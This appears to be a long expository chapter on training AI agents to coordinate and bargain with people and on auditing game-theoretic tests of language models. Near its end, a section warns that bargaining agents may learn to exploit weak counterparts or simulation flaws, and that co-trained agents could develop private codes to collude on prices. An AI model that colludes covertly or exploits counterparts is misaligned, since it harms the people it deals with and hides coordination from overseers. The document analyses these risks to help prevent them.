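Some of the failures were easy to see. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent had learned to use only one, so it waited for the person to deliver soup from that pot while the person was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually expected everyone to walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

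The clone was a crude model of people. It sometimes got stuck, so the researchers made it take a random action whenever it had stayed in place for three steps. It was still a better training partner than a copy of the agent. But a planning program that relied on one clone got caught in loops when it was paired with the other clone, and did worse than a planner that assumed a perfect partner. So an agent needs to be able to cope when its model of people is wrong.

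### Varied partners instead of human data

The clone may have helped because it resembled people, or simply because it behaved less predictably than a copy of the agent. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that variety alone can go a long way. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. Save each one at the start of training, when it acts almost at random, again when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
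2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to do well with all of them.

Partners from the 32 separate runs have different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet, and the saved versions differ in skill. Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

When Strouse and colleagues left out the early, less skilled versions, the number of soups delivered per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human clone and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. In a study with 114 people, the agent trained with the early versions scored higher than agents trained by self-play, in a jointly learning population or with a human clone, and people preferred working with it. The agent trained with a clone was at a disadvantage, though, because the clone learned from half of the data from only five human games per kitchen.

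All 96 partners in the pool were trained to earn the same reward, so they differed in skill and habits but not in goals. More training runs with that reward would not change this. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup, which takes extra steps in that kitchen. No partner in the pool does this, and the trained agent ruins the person's soup. Treating a refused $10 offer as an error is the same mistake, because in both cases the agent cannot represent a counterpart with other goals. The pool therefore also needs partners with preferences that the official reward does not favor.

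More recent work varies the situation as well as the partner. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if one agent had to handle many kitchens, since it could not memorise a routine for each. Natasha Jaques and colleagues later found that self-play across many kitchens helps agents coordinate with people, but they could not get good results from varying partners and kitchens together. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, got good results from varying both by also training the agent to predict what will happen next, which in a shared kitchen requires taking the partner's next move into account.

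Zhang and colleagues first tested the idea in a game in which two agents must meet at one of two places. Their agent scored about twice as much as one trained by self-play across many maps when the partners and meeting places were new. They then had 73 people play Overcooked with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The new agent earned the highest scores, and people rated it the most adaptable, even though most of the other agents had trained in those kitchens and it had not. The researchers could also read an estimate of the partner's skill from the agent's internal state. They had not trained the agent to estimate skill, so the estimate must have been useful for predicting or cooperating.

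### A ladder of levels

Level-k reasoning is another way to generate partners. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, trained one agent for each level in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and must play cards in the right order, using a limited supply of hints. The highest possible score is 25.

Self-play agents tend to invent private codes. In one earlier experiment, agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess. The ladder is meant to prevent this by starting with a level-0 player that picks legal moves at random. Its moves carry no hidden meaning, so a level-1 player can learn only from what the hints literally say. Each higher level learns to play well with the one below it.

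Training the levels one after another worked poorly, because each agent adapted too closely to a partner that had stopped changing. A level-5 agent scored 22.8 with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.0 with level-4 agents from other training runs. In about 20% of the games with those unfamiliar partners, the pair made so many mistakes that it lost all its points. Cui and colleagues then trained all five levels together, so each agent faced a partner that was still learning. The scores rose to 23.5 with training partners and 23.2 with partners from other runs, and the pairs lost all their points in under 1% of games.

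The table gives average scores, using the top level to represent each ladder. The human clone in the last column learned from about 209,000 games on a gaming website. Other-Play is a version of self-play that stops agents from basing codes on arbitrary features such as the names of the colors.

| Training method | With itself | With agents from other runs | With a human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
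| Levels one after another | 17.0 | 17.2 | 13.0 |
| Levels at the same time | 22.3 | 22.1 | 15.9 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, levels at the same time | 21.7 | 21.4 | 14.6 |
| Best response to all levels | 23.4 | 23.3 | 16.6 |

Other-Play scores best with itself but by far the worst with the human clone, so a developer who looked only at the first column would choose the wrong agent. The cognitive hierarchy did worse than plain level-k here, although it makes more sensible assumptions about beliefs. Cui and colleagues think this is because most of its training partners come from low levels. These partners give unreliable hints, so the agent has less reason to give hints itself. A model that predicts first-time players well can therefore be a poor source of training partners for a game people have practised.

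### Staying close to human play

The ladder and the varied population do without human data. The opposite approach starts from a clone of human players and improves it without letting it drift too far from them. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method for this called piKL. Each player maximises its expected payoff minus a penalty for departing from human play. The penalty is a parameter λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The solution is

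P(a) = h(a) × exp(v(a) / λ) / sum over all actions b of h(b) × exp(v(b) / λ)

Here h(a) is how often people choose action a in this situation, according to the clone, and v(a) is the action's expected payoff.

If people chose all actions equally often, this would be the logit formula with a precision of 1/λ. So λ here has the opposite meaning from λ in quantal response models. The larger it is, the closer the player stays to human habits and the less it responds to payoffs. Suppose people choose among three moves as in the first row of this table.

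| | Move A, worth 10 | Move B, worth 12 | Move C, worth 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human frequency | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| λ = 10 | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| λ = 1 | 23% | 70% | 7% |
| λ = 0.1 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With λ = 1, the player mostly chooses B, which is nearly as good as C and much more familiar to people. That choice is sensible if C's value depends on a partner understanding an unusual move.

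Adding some search also makes the clone better at predicting people's moves. In chess, a clone of players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves, which rose to 54.3% with a search that kept its choices close to the clone's. With some settings in chess and Go, the clone with search also won more than 90% of its games against the clone without it. A network that only imitates people's moves seems to miss some of their planning.

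*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diplodocus, an agent that plays a version of Diplomacy without conversation. In this board game, seven players compete for control of Europe and need one another's support to advance. During training, Diplodocus assumed that each player had a hidden type, λ, drawn at random from a small set of values. Players with a high λ followed human habits closely, while those with a low λ calculated more. Diplodocus used a low λ to choose its own moves, so it could expect human mistakes without copying them.

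Two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents played in a 200-game tournament. Each game had one agent and six people, so an average player would score about 14%.

| Agent | Partners it expected | Score among AI agents | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Copies of itself | 13% | 13% |
| BRBot | Human clones | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | A mix of types | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | A mix of types | 28% | 27% |

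DORA, the self-play agent, had been superhuman in a two-player version of the same game, so its score shows that success through self-play with two players does not guarantee success with more. Diplodocus's advantage over BRBot in games with people is within the margin of error, since each score has a standard error of about 4 points. In games with AI agents, the standard error is only 1 point, so the gap of 10 points or more is clear. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute that gap to BRBot having learned to rely on blunders that a clone makes but a person usually would not.

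The penalty has to stay in place throughout training. Another agent in the comparison began as a human clone and then continued with ordinary self-play, without the penalty. It scored only 15% among AI agents, and its predictions of human moves got worse as training went on. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied the method to Hanabi, again using a spread of λ values to represent players of different skill. In the same year, Meta combined piKL with a language model in Cicero, an agent that conversed with other players in Diplomacy and scored more than twice the human average in an online league.

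Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often use a similar penalty, but it usually keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. This preserves the model's style and general knowledge. It does not make the model's forecasts of people more accurate, because the earlier version's forecasts may already have overestimated how well people calculate.

### Training with noise and caution

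The methods so far need a supply of partners or human data. A newer approach builds doubt about the partner into the agent's goal. In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses with some noise, as in the ordinary quantal response model, but evaluates its options as if the others might behave worse than expected.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, turned this into a training algorithm. While an agent learns to work with its partner, it also trains against an adversary that learns to play the partner's part as harmfully as it can, but is penalized for departing from what the partner actually does. This resembles the restricted Nash response, which also limits how far an imagined opponent can stray from a model.

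For a fixed action of the agent's, the effect is the same as replacing the average payoff with a cautious value:

cautious value = −(1/ρ) × ln(average of exp(−ρ × payoff))

The parameter ρ sets the degree of caution. The formula gives the ordinary average when ρ is near 0 and approaches the worst possible payoff as ρ grows.

In a game from Qu and colleagues, two players each get 1 if at least one of them does a job, and whoever does it loses 0.4. If the partner does the job 90% of the time, an agent that rests gets 0.9 on average and one that works gets 0.6 for certain, so an ordinary agent rests. With ρ = 5, resting has a cautious value of only 0.45, which is less than 0.6, so the agent works.

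This caution requires noise in the partner's behavior. If the partner always did the job, the adversary could not stop doing it without incurring an infinite penalty, and resting would look perfectly safe. A quantal response model gives every action some probability, so the agent always has a reason to be cautious.

Free-riding is a common result of ordinary training. Qu and colleagues built a small simulated kitchen in which two cooks share the reward for putting onions in a pot, but each loses reward for its own steps. With the standard algorithm, one cook always learned to avoid moving while the other did the work. Two cooks that avoid moving, paired from different training runs, achieve very little together. With the cautious algorithm, both cooks contributed, and they scored higher with both their training partners and new ones. In a game of tag, cautious agents did slightly worse with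 their training partners but much better with new ones.

Caution can also prevent cooperation. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, trained agents in a version of the stag hunt. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. If the partner hunts the stag 90% of the time, hunting it too is worth 3.6 on average, but with ρ = 5 its cautious value is 0.46, so the cautious agent hunts the hare. In the experiment, the most cautious pairs earned about 20 points together, and the least cautious about 60.

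Caution makes the agent work harder in the shared job, because its own effort makes up for a missing partner, but makes it give up in the stag hunt, where its effort is worthless without one. Most deals are more like the stag hunt, since an agent that prepares for a sale gets nothing if the other side backs out. A developer should therefore be wary of building much caution into a bargaining agent's training.

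A moderate amount helped in Overcooked. Gonzales and colleagues replaced a trained partner's action with a fixed one 30% of the time. Moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their score, while agents trained towards Nash equilibrium or ordinary quantal response kept less than 40%. Noise alone was also of little use with unfamiliar partners, so the benefit seems to come from the caution. (In these experiments a lower setting means more caution, whereas in those of Qu and colleagues a higher one does, so developers can't copy settings from one to the other.)

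These equilibria are also easier to learn. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) gives conditions on caution and noise under which there is only one equilibrium and a standard learning algorithm reaches it. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) does the same for actor-critic algorithms. When there is only one equilibrium, separately trained agents cannot end up in different ones, and small errors in their estimates change their behavior only a little.

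But a single equilibrium does not guarantee good coordination. Suppose two agents want to meet at one of two interchangeable cafés. If there is only one equilibrium, each agent must choose each café half the time, so they miss each other in half of their attempts. They would do better with a shared convention or a short message.

### Prompting and fine-tuning language models

A language model's assumptions about its counterparts can be changed by prompting, without any training. In K-Level Reasoning, a prompting method published by Yadong Zhang and colleagues in 2025, the model predicts what each opponent will do from that opponent's perspective, then chooses its response. At higher levels, the predicted opponent also predicts the others, and so on. This makes the model's assumptions about its opponents explicit, so a developer can read and correct them.

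The method has two weaknesses for an agent that deals with strangers. Someone has to choose the number of levels, and in the guessing game, a level-5 player can lose to a level-2 player. The predictions also come from the same model that may overestimate how rationally people reason. If it predicts that a seller will calculate perfectly, further levels of reasoning will build on that error.

Fine-tuning on human choices addresses the second weakness. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur (*Nature*, 2025) by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur captures the variety among people better than the best general models do, but those models predict the averages better. A developer could therefore take the spread from Centaur and the average from a general model, then check the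 combination on new data.

A model like Centaur is better suited to forecasting people than to acting for a user. An agent that learns to choose as people do also learns to overlook dominant choices and ignore group size. In the Overcooked experiments, an agent trained to work well with a clone did better than the clone. An assistant could likewise use a model trained on human choices to predict the other side's reply, and a separate calculation to choose its own offer.

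There is less evidence on training language models through interaction with different partners. Qu and colleagues ran a small test in which two models, each with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, solved school mathematics problems over three rounds and saw each other's previous answers. A problem counted as solved only if both models finished with the right answer. When partners of different sizes met for the first time, cautious training raised the success rate by 2–4 percentage points in five of six pairings and by 14 points in the sixth. When paired with an untrained model from another family, the cautiously trained models' own accuracy was 2–8 points higher.

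In this test, a weak model can succeed by copying a strong one. The smallest model was right only 40% of the time when paired with the untrained partner, but when it was paired with the largest model, both were right on 87% of problems, so it must have adopted many of its partner's answers. This is useful in a team, but an assistant that trusted a seller's claims in the same way would serve its user badly. The cautious training also assumed that both sides want the same outcome, so the gains may not carry over to bargaining.

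### A recipe for a bargaining assistant

These methods can be combined into a program for training an assistant that buys and sells for users, but the program as a whole has not been tested.

**The agent should train against a varied pool of counterparts.** Some should use only one or two steps of reasoning, with varying amounts of randomness in their choices. Others should be models trained to imitate human negotiators, or language models of various ages and from various companies. The pool should also include counterparts who refuse unfair offers, who never concede, or who pretend to be weak until the stakes rise. Some should adapt during a negotiation, because people do. The goods, prices and deadlines should vary too, or the agent may learn a routine that fits only one kind of deal.

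The program draws a counterpart at the start of each negotiation without telling the agent the counterpart's type. The agent has to infer the type from the counterpart's moves or choose an action that does well against several types. Before each offer, the agent should also state the probability it assigns to each possible reply and receive a small reward for accuracy. These predictions would serve the same purpose as predicting the next state did in Overcooked.

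**Training should score both the average and the bad cases.** Suppose an agent can make one offer to split $100. In its pool of counterparts, 75% accept $10 or more, 20% want at least $40, and 5% insist on $90. The table shows what the user receives. The shortfall is how much more the agent could have obtained if it had known the counterpart's type.

| Offer | From the 75% | From the 20% | From the 5% | Average | Largest shortfall |
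|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $90 | $0 | $0 | $67.50 | $60 |
| $40 | $60 | $60 | $0 | $57 | $30 |
| $90 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $80 |

An agent that maximises its average result offers $10. One that maximises its worst result offers $90, because only that offer is certain to earn anything. It makes more sense to penalise the largest shortfall from the best result possible with each counterpart, since the agent shouldn't lose points for missing a deal that the counterpart would never have accepted. If the score is the average minus half the largest shortfall, offers of $10, $40 and $90 get 37.5, 42 and −30, so the agent learns to offer $40.

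**Developers should keep some types of counterpart out of training.** These should be whole types, not just new copies of familiar ones. The agents that Strouse and colleagues trained did well with beginners they had never met, but the researchers point out that the agents had practised with other beginners of the same kind. A developer could leave out every model from one company, or all counterparts who care about fairness, then test the agent with them.

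### How the training can go wrong

A scoring rule like this can teach an agent to find and exploit weak counterparts who will accept a bad deal. Suppose the agent in the example above can haggle first and learns to identify each counterpart's type. It then offers $10 to the first group, $40 to the second and $90 to the third. The user receives $80 on average and the shortfall is always zero, so this is the best possible score. If the developer gives no credit for gains above $60, the agent has no reason to offer anyone less than $40, but the user's average falls to $57.50.

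An agent can also learn to exploit flaws in the simulation. BRBot relied on blunders that only a clone would make, and a bargaining agent might discover that simulated sellers always give in after the fourth refusal. Exploiting this would raise its score in training but annoy real sellers. Regularly replacing the clones with new ones trained on recent negotiations between people and the current agent would remove some of these flaws. Carroll and colleagues suggested a similar remedy for their simulated kitchen.

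The proportions in the training pool matter even if every type is realistic, because the agent learns them as its starting belief. In Beard and Beil's game, an agent would learn to rely on player B if 99% of the simulated B players chose well, though it should play safe if the real figure is 95%. More training against the same pool would only make the agent more confident in the wrong choice. Developers should therefore train with several mixtures, especially when a small change in the proportions would reverse the best action.

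Finally, agents that train together may develop private codes, as the Hanabi players did. Two shopping agents from the same company might learn to use an odd opening price as a signal to split the gain evenly. This could help both users, but a person who happened to name that price would get a response they did not expect. If both agents were selling to the same buyer, they could use such a signal to keep prices high. Training agents with partners from separate runs makes codes less likely to form, because a signal is useless with a partner that has never learned it.

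## Testing what an agent assumes

Training shapes what an agent expects of its counterparts, but nobody can determine those expectations by inspecting the finished model. A developer has to infer them from the agent's actions, and sometimes from the reasoning it writes before acting. The inference fails if two different assumptions lead to the same action.

### Giving each level its own action

Researchers have used a game in which two players divide a pool of items to measure how many steps ahead language models reason. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) shows that this game cannot separate a level-0 player, who does not think about the other player at all, from a level-2 player, who thinks two steps ahead. Suppose there are ten identical books, and both players get nothing if they claim more than ten in total. A level-0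 player claims seven. A level-1 player expects this and claims the remaining three. A level-2 player expects a claim of three and so also claims seven.

Zhang and Sarkar require a test game to be level-k distinguishable. If a(k) is the action of a level-k player, a game distinguishes the levels up to K if

a(j) ≠ a(k) whenever 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K

Every game with a limited number of actions has a highest possible K, because once there are more levels than actions, at least two levels must share an action. Rock-paper-scissors can distinguish three levels at most. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, every level above 0 defects.

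The ordinary guessing game meets the condition, but language models have probably read many explanations of it, so Zhang and Sarkar invented a new game, Ring 11–20. Five players sit in a ring, and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20. Each player scores the number they picked, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbor's number, and another 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbor's. Level-0 players ignore the bonuses and pick 20. Players at higher levels expect both neighbors to be one level below them.

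| Level | Number expected from both neighbors | Score for going 3 below | Score for going 7 above | Score for picking 20 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 + 10 = 27 | – | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 + 10 = 24 | – | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 + 10 = 21 | – | 20 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 18 + 3 = 21 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 + 10 = 25 | – | 20 | 15 |

From level 0 to level 9, the sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13. Level 10 goes back to 20.

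The jumps from 11 to 18 and from 12 to 19 reveal when a model is taking a shortcut. A model that works out the first few numbers and then keeps subtracting 3 would pick 8 at level 4, which doesn't match any level.

### Four models against ten levels of opponent

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro on Ring 11–20 and on new versions of three known games:

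- In the modified 11–20 game, players ask for 50 to 70 points. Asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent earns a bonus of 24, and asking for exactly 1 less earns 8.
- In the all-pay auction, two players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize of 12, and the loser has to pay too.
- In the Nash demand game, two players each demand a share of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the lower bidder gets 80% of what it demanded and the other gets nothing.

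The opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9. In some trials the prompt included the opponent's level, and in others the model could look at 30 of the opponent's past moves instead. The table shows how often the models chose the best reply to a player of the opponent's level.

| Game | Sonnet 4.6, told the level | Other three models, told the level | All four models, shown past moves |
|---|---|---|---|
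| Modified 11–20 | 49% | 88.5–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 87.5–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand | 49% | 83.5–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

When Sonnet made an error, it was usually off by one level. When the opponent's level was known, Sonnet came within one level of the right answer in at least 91% of trials in every game. It worked out each best response correctly but stopped one step early. In the modified 11–20 game, for example, a level-5 opponent requests 60, so the best request is 58. A model that stops one step early predicts a request of 62 and requests 60. This one-level error lowers its score from 82 to 60.

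Sonnet began to fall short at the point where the prompts switched from describing opponents in words, which they did up to level 3, to giving their level as a number. Sonnet may therefore have misread what "Level 5" meant rather than had trouble with longer chains of reasoning.

Zhang and Sarkar also compared the moves the models expected from their opponents with the moves the models made. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each player's written reasoning without seeing the player's move and recorded which move the player expected from its opponent. When the players knew the opponent's level, their expectations and moves nearly always implied the same depth of reasoning, so a wrong move usually followed from a wrong expectation. The true agreement is probably somewhat lower, because the comparison excludes trials whose reasoning was too unclear to classify.

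### When the better reply counts as an error

The scoring may explain much of the drop in the last column, so the low scores don't necessarily show that models are bad at learning from an opponent's moves. Zhang and Sarkar generated the past moves with the quantal response formula, so the opponents made errors. But they counted a reply as correct only if it was the best reply to an opponent who makes no errors.

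In the all-pay auction, the formula's least noisy setting, which the table uses, makes a level-5 opponent bid 5 in 63% of rounds, 6 in 23% and 7 in 9%. The test counts a bid of 6 as correct. But if the opponent keeps bidding this way, a bid of 6 earns 3.0 on average and a bid of 7 earns 3.9, because 7 also beats the opponent's bids of 6. The same calculation favors bidding one more than the "correct" answer against every opponent from level 1 to level 8. The models were within one level of the "correct" answer in 77.5–89.5% of the auction trials.

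The next table gives an example from each of three games, calculated from the formula for the past moves.

| Game and opponent | Answer counted as correct | Its average payoff | Better answer | Its average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction, level 5 | 6 | 3.0 | 7 | 3.9 |
| Nash demand, level 5 | 14 | 5.5 | 12 | 8.4 |
| Modified 11–20, level 9 | 50 | 68.3 | 70 | 70.0 |

In the Nash demand game, the better answer is two levels away from the "correct" one, which may be why allowing for errors of one level barely raised the scores. In the modified 11–20 game, the opponent's errors seldom change the best reply, and the models scored well except against the level-9 opponent. They identified that opponent almost perfectly, yet asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 choice, but a certain 70 points is better than an average of 68.3.

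The published scores do not show how much payoff the models lost, so some of their replies may still have been poor. A test with error-prone opponents should measure that loss directly.

### An audit of missing answers

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the study. The earlier version compared seven language models over 1,855 games and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (pieces of text). Some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software then filled in a move without reporting an error.

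| Game | Move recorded for an empty answer | Share of Kimi K2's answers affected | How the model appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing game | The lowest claim | 99.5% | It never bluffs |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% | It is ruthless |
| Sealed-bid auction | The equilibrium bid | 89% | It bids perfectly |

The first version of the study had praised Kimi K2 for the timing of its defections. The invented moves also distorted the results of models that did answer. In the bluffing game, easy wins against opponents that didn't answer raised those models' ratings by 43 to 176 points.

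Similar defaults are still in use. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) both record a defection if the software cannot read a model's answer after one retry. This does little harm if such answers are rare, but a reader needs to know how many there were.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found that they had compared the bluffing with the wrong equilibrium. In this game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points. Challenging a bluff earns 4, and challenging an honest claim costs 2. If a claim is a bluff with probability p, a challenge is worth

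4p − 2(1 − p)

which is zero when p is one-third. In the equilibrium they computed, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and everyone else is honest. They spread their bluffs so that exactly a third of the claims at each level from 3 to 6 are bluffs. Among players holding 1, 2 or 3, the bluffing rate is therefore two-thirds.

The first version gave this rate as 0.340, based on payoffs that differed from those in the software. The models seemed to have learned the equilibrium because the recorded rate in the last two rounds was 0.344, but that figure included the invented honest claims. Without them, the rate was 0.515, which is not close to 0.340 or two-thirds.

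How often GPT-4o-mini bluffed depended heavily on how the rules were presented. It bluffed 8% of the time when the rules came with a story about claims and challenges, 67% with a formal description of the same game, and 65% with a bare list of payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58% to 59% of the time with all three versions. The versions differed in more than style, since only the story version used the word "bluff" and only the other two displayed the range of legal claims in every round. A developer who had tested GPT-4o-mini only with the story version would have had a poor idea of how it would play with the other two.

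### What fitted numbers leave out

A model's fitted precision, λ, can be a misleading measure of its rationality. In the audit's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the fitted λ was 0 for all six models with usable data. A λ of 0 means choosing at random, but about 90% of the valid answers were cooperative. The payoffs used in the fit mostly favored defection, so a higher λ would have fit the answers even worse.

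The λ values for the bluffing game are also hard to interpret. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted them using the mistaken payoffs from their first version and a fixed rule for each model's beliefs about its opponent. The temperature setting, which controls how randomly a language model samples its text, also affects λ. GPT-4o-mini had the highest value, 1.11, even though a change of wording made it bluff eight times as much.

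A much simpler model, which assumed that each language model bluffs at a fixed rate whether it holds a 1, 2 or 3, also predicted the choices at least as well as the quantal response formula. But an overall rate can hide differences between cards. Claude Haiku bluffed 73% of the time overall, not far from the equilibrium's two-thirds, but it bluffed 50% of the time with a 1 and 88% with a 3. In equilibrium, a player always bluffs with a 1 and never with a 3.

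In *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025), Jia, Yuan and colleagues applied a related method to 22 language models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun warn that without a check for missing answers and a comparison with a fixed rate, differences in such fits may reflect habits or software defaults instead of reasoning.

Fitted levels raise a similar problem. For CHBench, Liu and colleagues had six models from the GPT-4o generation play 15 small games for 30 rounds each, and estimated the levels that best explained their choices. Without memory or advice, the average levels under the level-k model ranged from 0.66 to 1.13. Giving DeepSeek a full record of past rounds raised its average from 0.66 to 1.46. Letting GPT-4o talk to an advisor, another copy of the same model, lowered its average from 1.10 to 0.60. Liu and colleagues conclude that memory improves strategic reasoning and that chat harms it.

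The fitted levels cannot establish this. With only two actions in a game, four levels cannot each have a different action, so the estimates depend partly on how the formula assigns choices that fit more than one level. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that cooperates because it cares about the joint result looks like level 0 or like a player making errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that chat makes models more cooperative, which would lower the fitted level without making the reasoning worse.

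They also consider it a strength of the benchmark that each model's level changed little across opponents. This stability is good if the aim is to measure a fixed trait, but an agent that ignored its opponents would also get a stable level.

### Games that models already know

Four of CHBench's games are classics such as the prisoner's dilemma. Liu and colleagues argue that a model cannot have memorised them in training, because each name covers many games with different payoffs. But a model can still learn which action usually goes with each name and repeat it without examining the payoffs.

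Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that answered perfectly on textbook games. They then gave it random payoff tables for two-player zero-sum games, without names or stories. Even counting the best of four attempts, it came close to equilibrium in only 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Always picking the action with the best worst case would have succeeded in 72% of the two-action games. Showing the model three solved examples cut its success in two-action games from 34% to 10%.

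Textbook games often have an obvious answer, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop. Results from one small model are also limited evidence about the strongest ones. But Qwen could learn the skill. After training on random games with two or three actions, it succeeded in 61% of random games with five.

Developers can also change the payoffs of a familiar game. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) tripled the stakes in rock-paper-scissors whenever rock meets paper. In the new equilibrium, players choose scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. A player who still chooses each move equally often loses an average of two-thirds of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper. Georgousis and colleagues found that models had trouble adjusting to such changes. In Zhang and Sarkar's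 summary, the models kept playing the standard strategy after the equilibrium changed.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, changed a bargaining game in a similar way. Refusing a proposed split of 100 points normally leaves both players with nothing, but here it gave the responder 40. A responder who wants points should therefore refuse anything below 40, and so should one who resents unfair offers. Of the twelve models tested, only the one trained to reason at length set the right threshold. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. All twelve were small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, so larger models may do better.

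### A test protocol

A developer can combine these lessons into a six-part protocol. Before starting, the developer should set an output limit long enough for the agent to finish its answers, save the raw text, and record a missing answer as missing.

Each game used to test an agent should come in several versions, as Bin Tareaf's do. One keeps the familiar rules, another keeps the payoffs but changes the story, and a third changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer loses. If the agent fails only in the third, it is probably repeating a remembered answer. If its choices change when only the story does, it is reacting to the wording. The order and names of the options should vary too, since swapping the order of two actions lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in one of Bin Tareaf's models. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) avoids familiar names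 by calling the three moves in rock-paper-scissors J, Q and Z.

**Counterparts of known type.** The agent should play against programs whose rules the developer wrote, such as a noisy level-1 player or a buyer who refuses lopsided deals, so that the developer can calculate the best action exactly. This would catch an agent that treats everyone alike, but only if the types require different actions. Georgousis and colleagues count a model as comprehending its opponent from the round after which it earns at least as much as the opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds. Against an opponent that always defects, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often met this standard from round 1, before they had seen any moves. A model that always defects would also meet it. Testing the same model against a tit-for-tat player would show whether it had understood its opponent.

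**Elicited beliefs.** The agent should state its forecast before each move, as in the training program. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) separates failures in forming a belief, updating it and acting on it, and stated forecasts help the developer tell these apart. They would also expose an agent that makes a good offer for a bad reason. For example, an agent that always proposes an even split will fail when an even split is a mistake. Asking for a forecast may change what the agent does, so the developer should leave the question out of half the trials and compare the actions.

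**Swapped labels.** The test should label the same counterpart program "human" in some trials and "AI" in others. Kim found that such labels can change a model's guess before it has seen any moves. Some initial difference is reasonable, because people and AI agents behave differently. It should shrink as the agent sees identical moves under both labels, and if it does not, the agent is relying on a stereotype.

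A label such as "copy" can also imply that the counterpart will make similar choices to the agent's. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. When the counterpart's choices matched their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves. The developer should therefore vary whether the counterpart is a copy separately from whether it tends to make the same choices.

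**The payoff lost through wrong beliefs.** The developer should also measure what wrong forecasts cost the user. Let V(x) be the average payoff of action x against the counterpart's real behavior. The agent's loss then splits into two parts:

V(best action) − V(action taken) = [V(best action) − V(best response to stated belief)] + [V(best response to stated belief) − V(action taken)]

The first bracket is the loss from the agent's belief, and the second is the loss from failing to act on that belief. Suppose an agent can offer a counterpart $20 or $40 out of $100, and the counterpart accepts $20 half the time and $40 nine times in ten. Offering $20 earns the user $40 on average, and offering $40 earns $54.

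| Stated chance of acceptance for $20 and $40 | Agent's offer | Loss from the belief | Loss from the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 95% | $20 | $14 | $0 |
| 60% and 90% | $40 | $0 | $0 |
| 50% and 90% | $20 | $0 | $14 |

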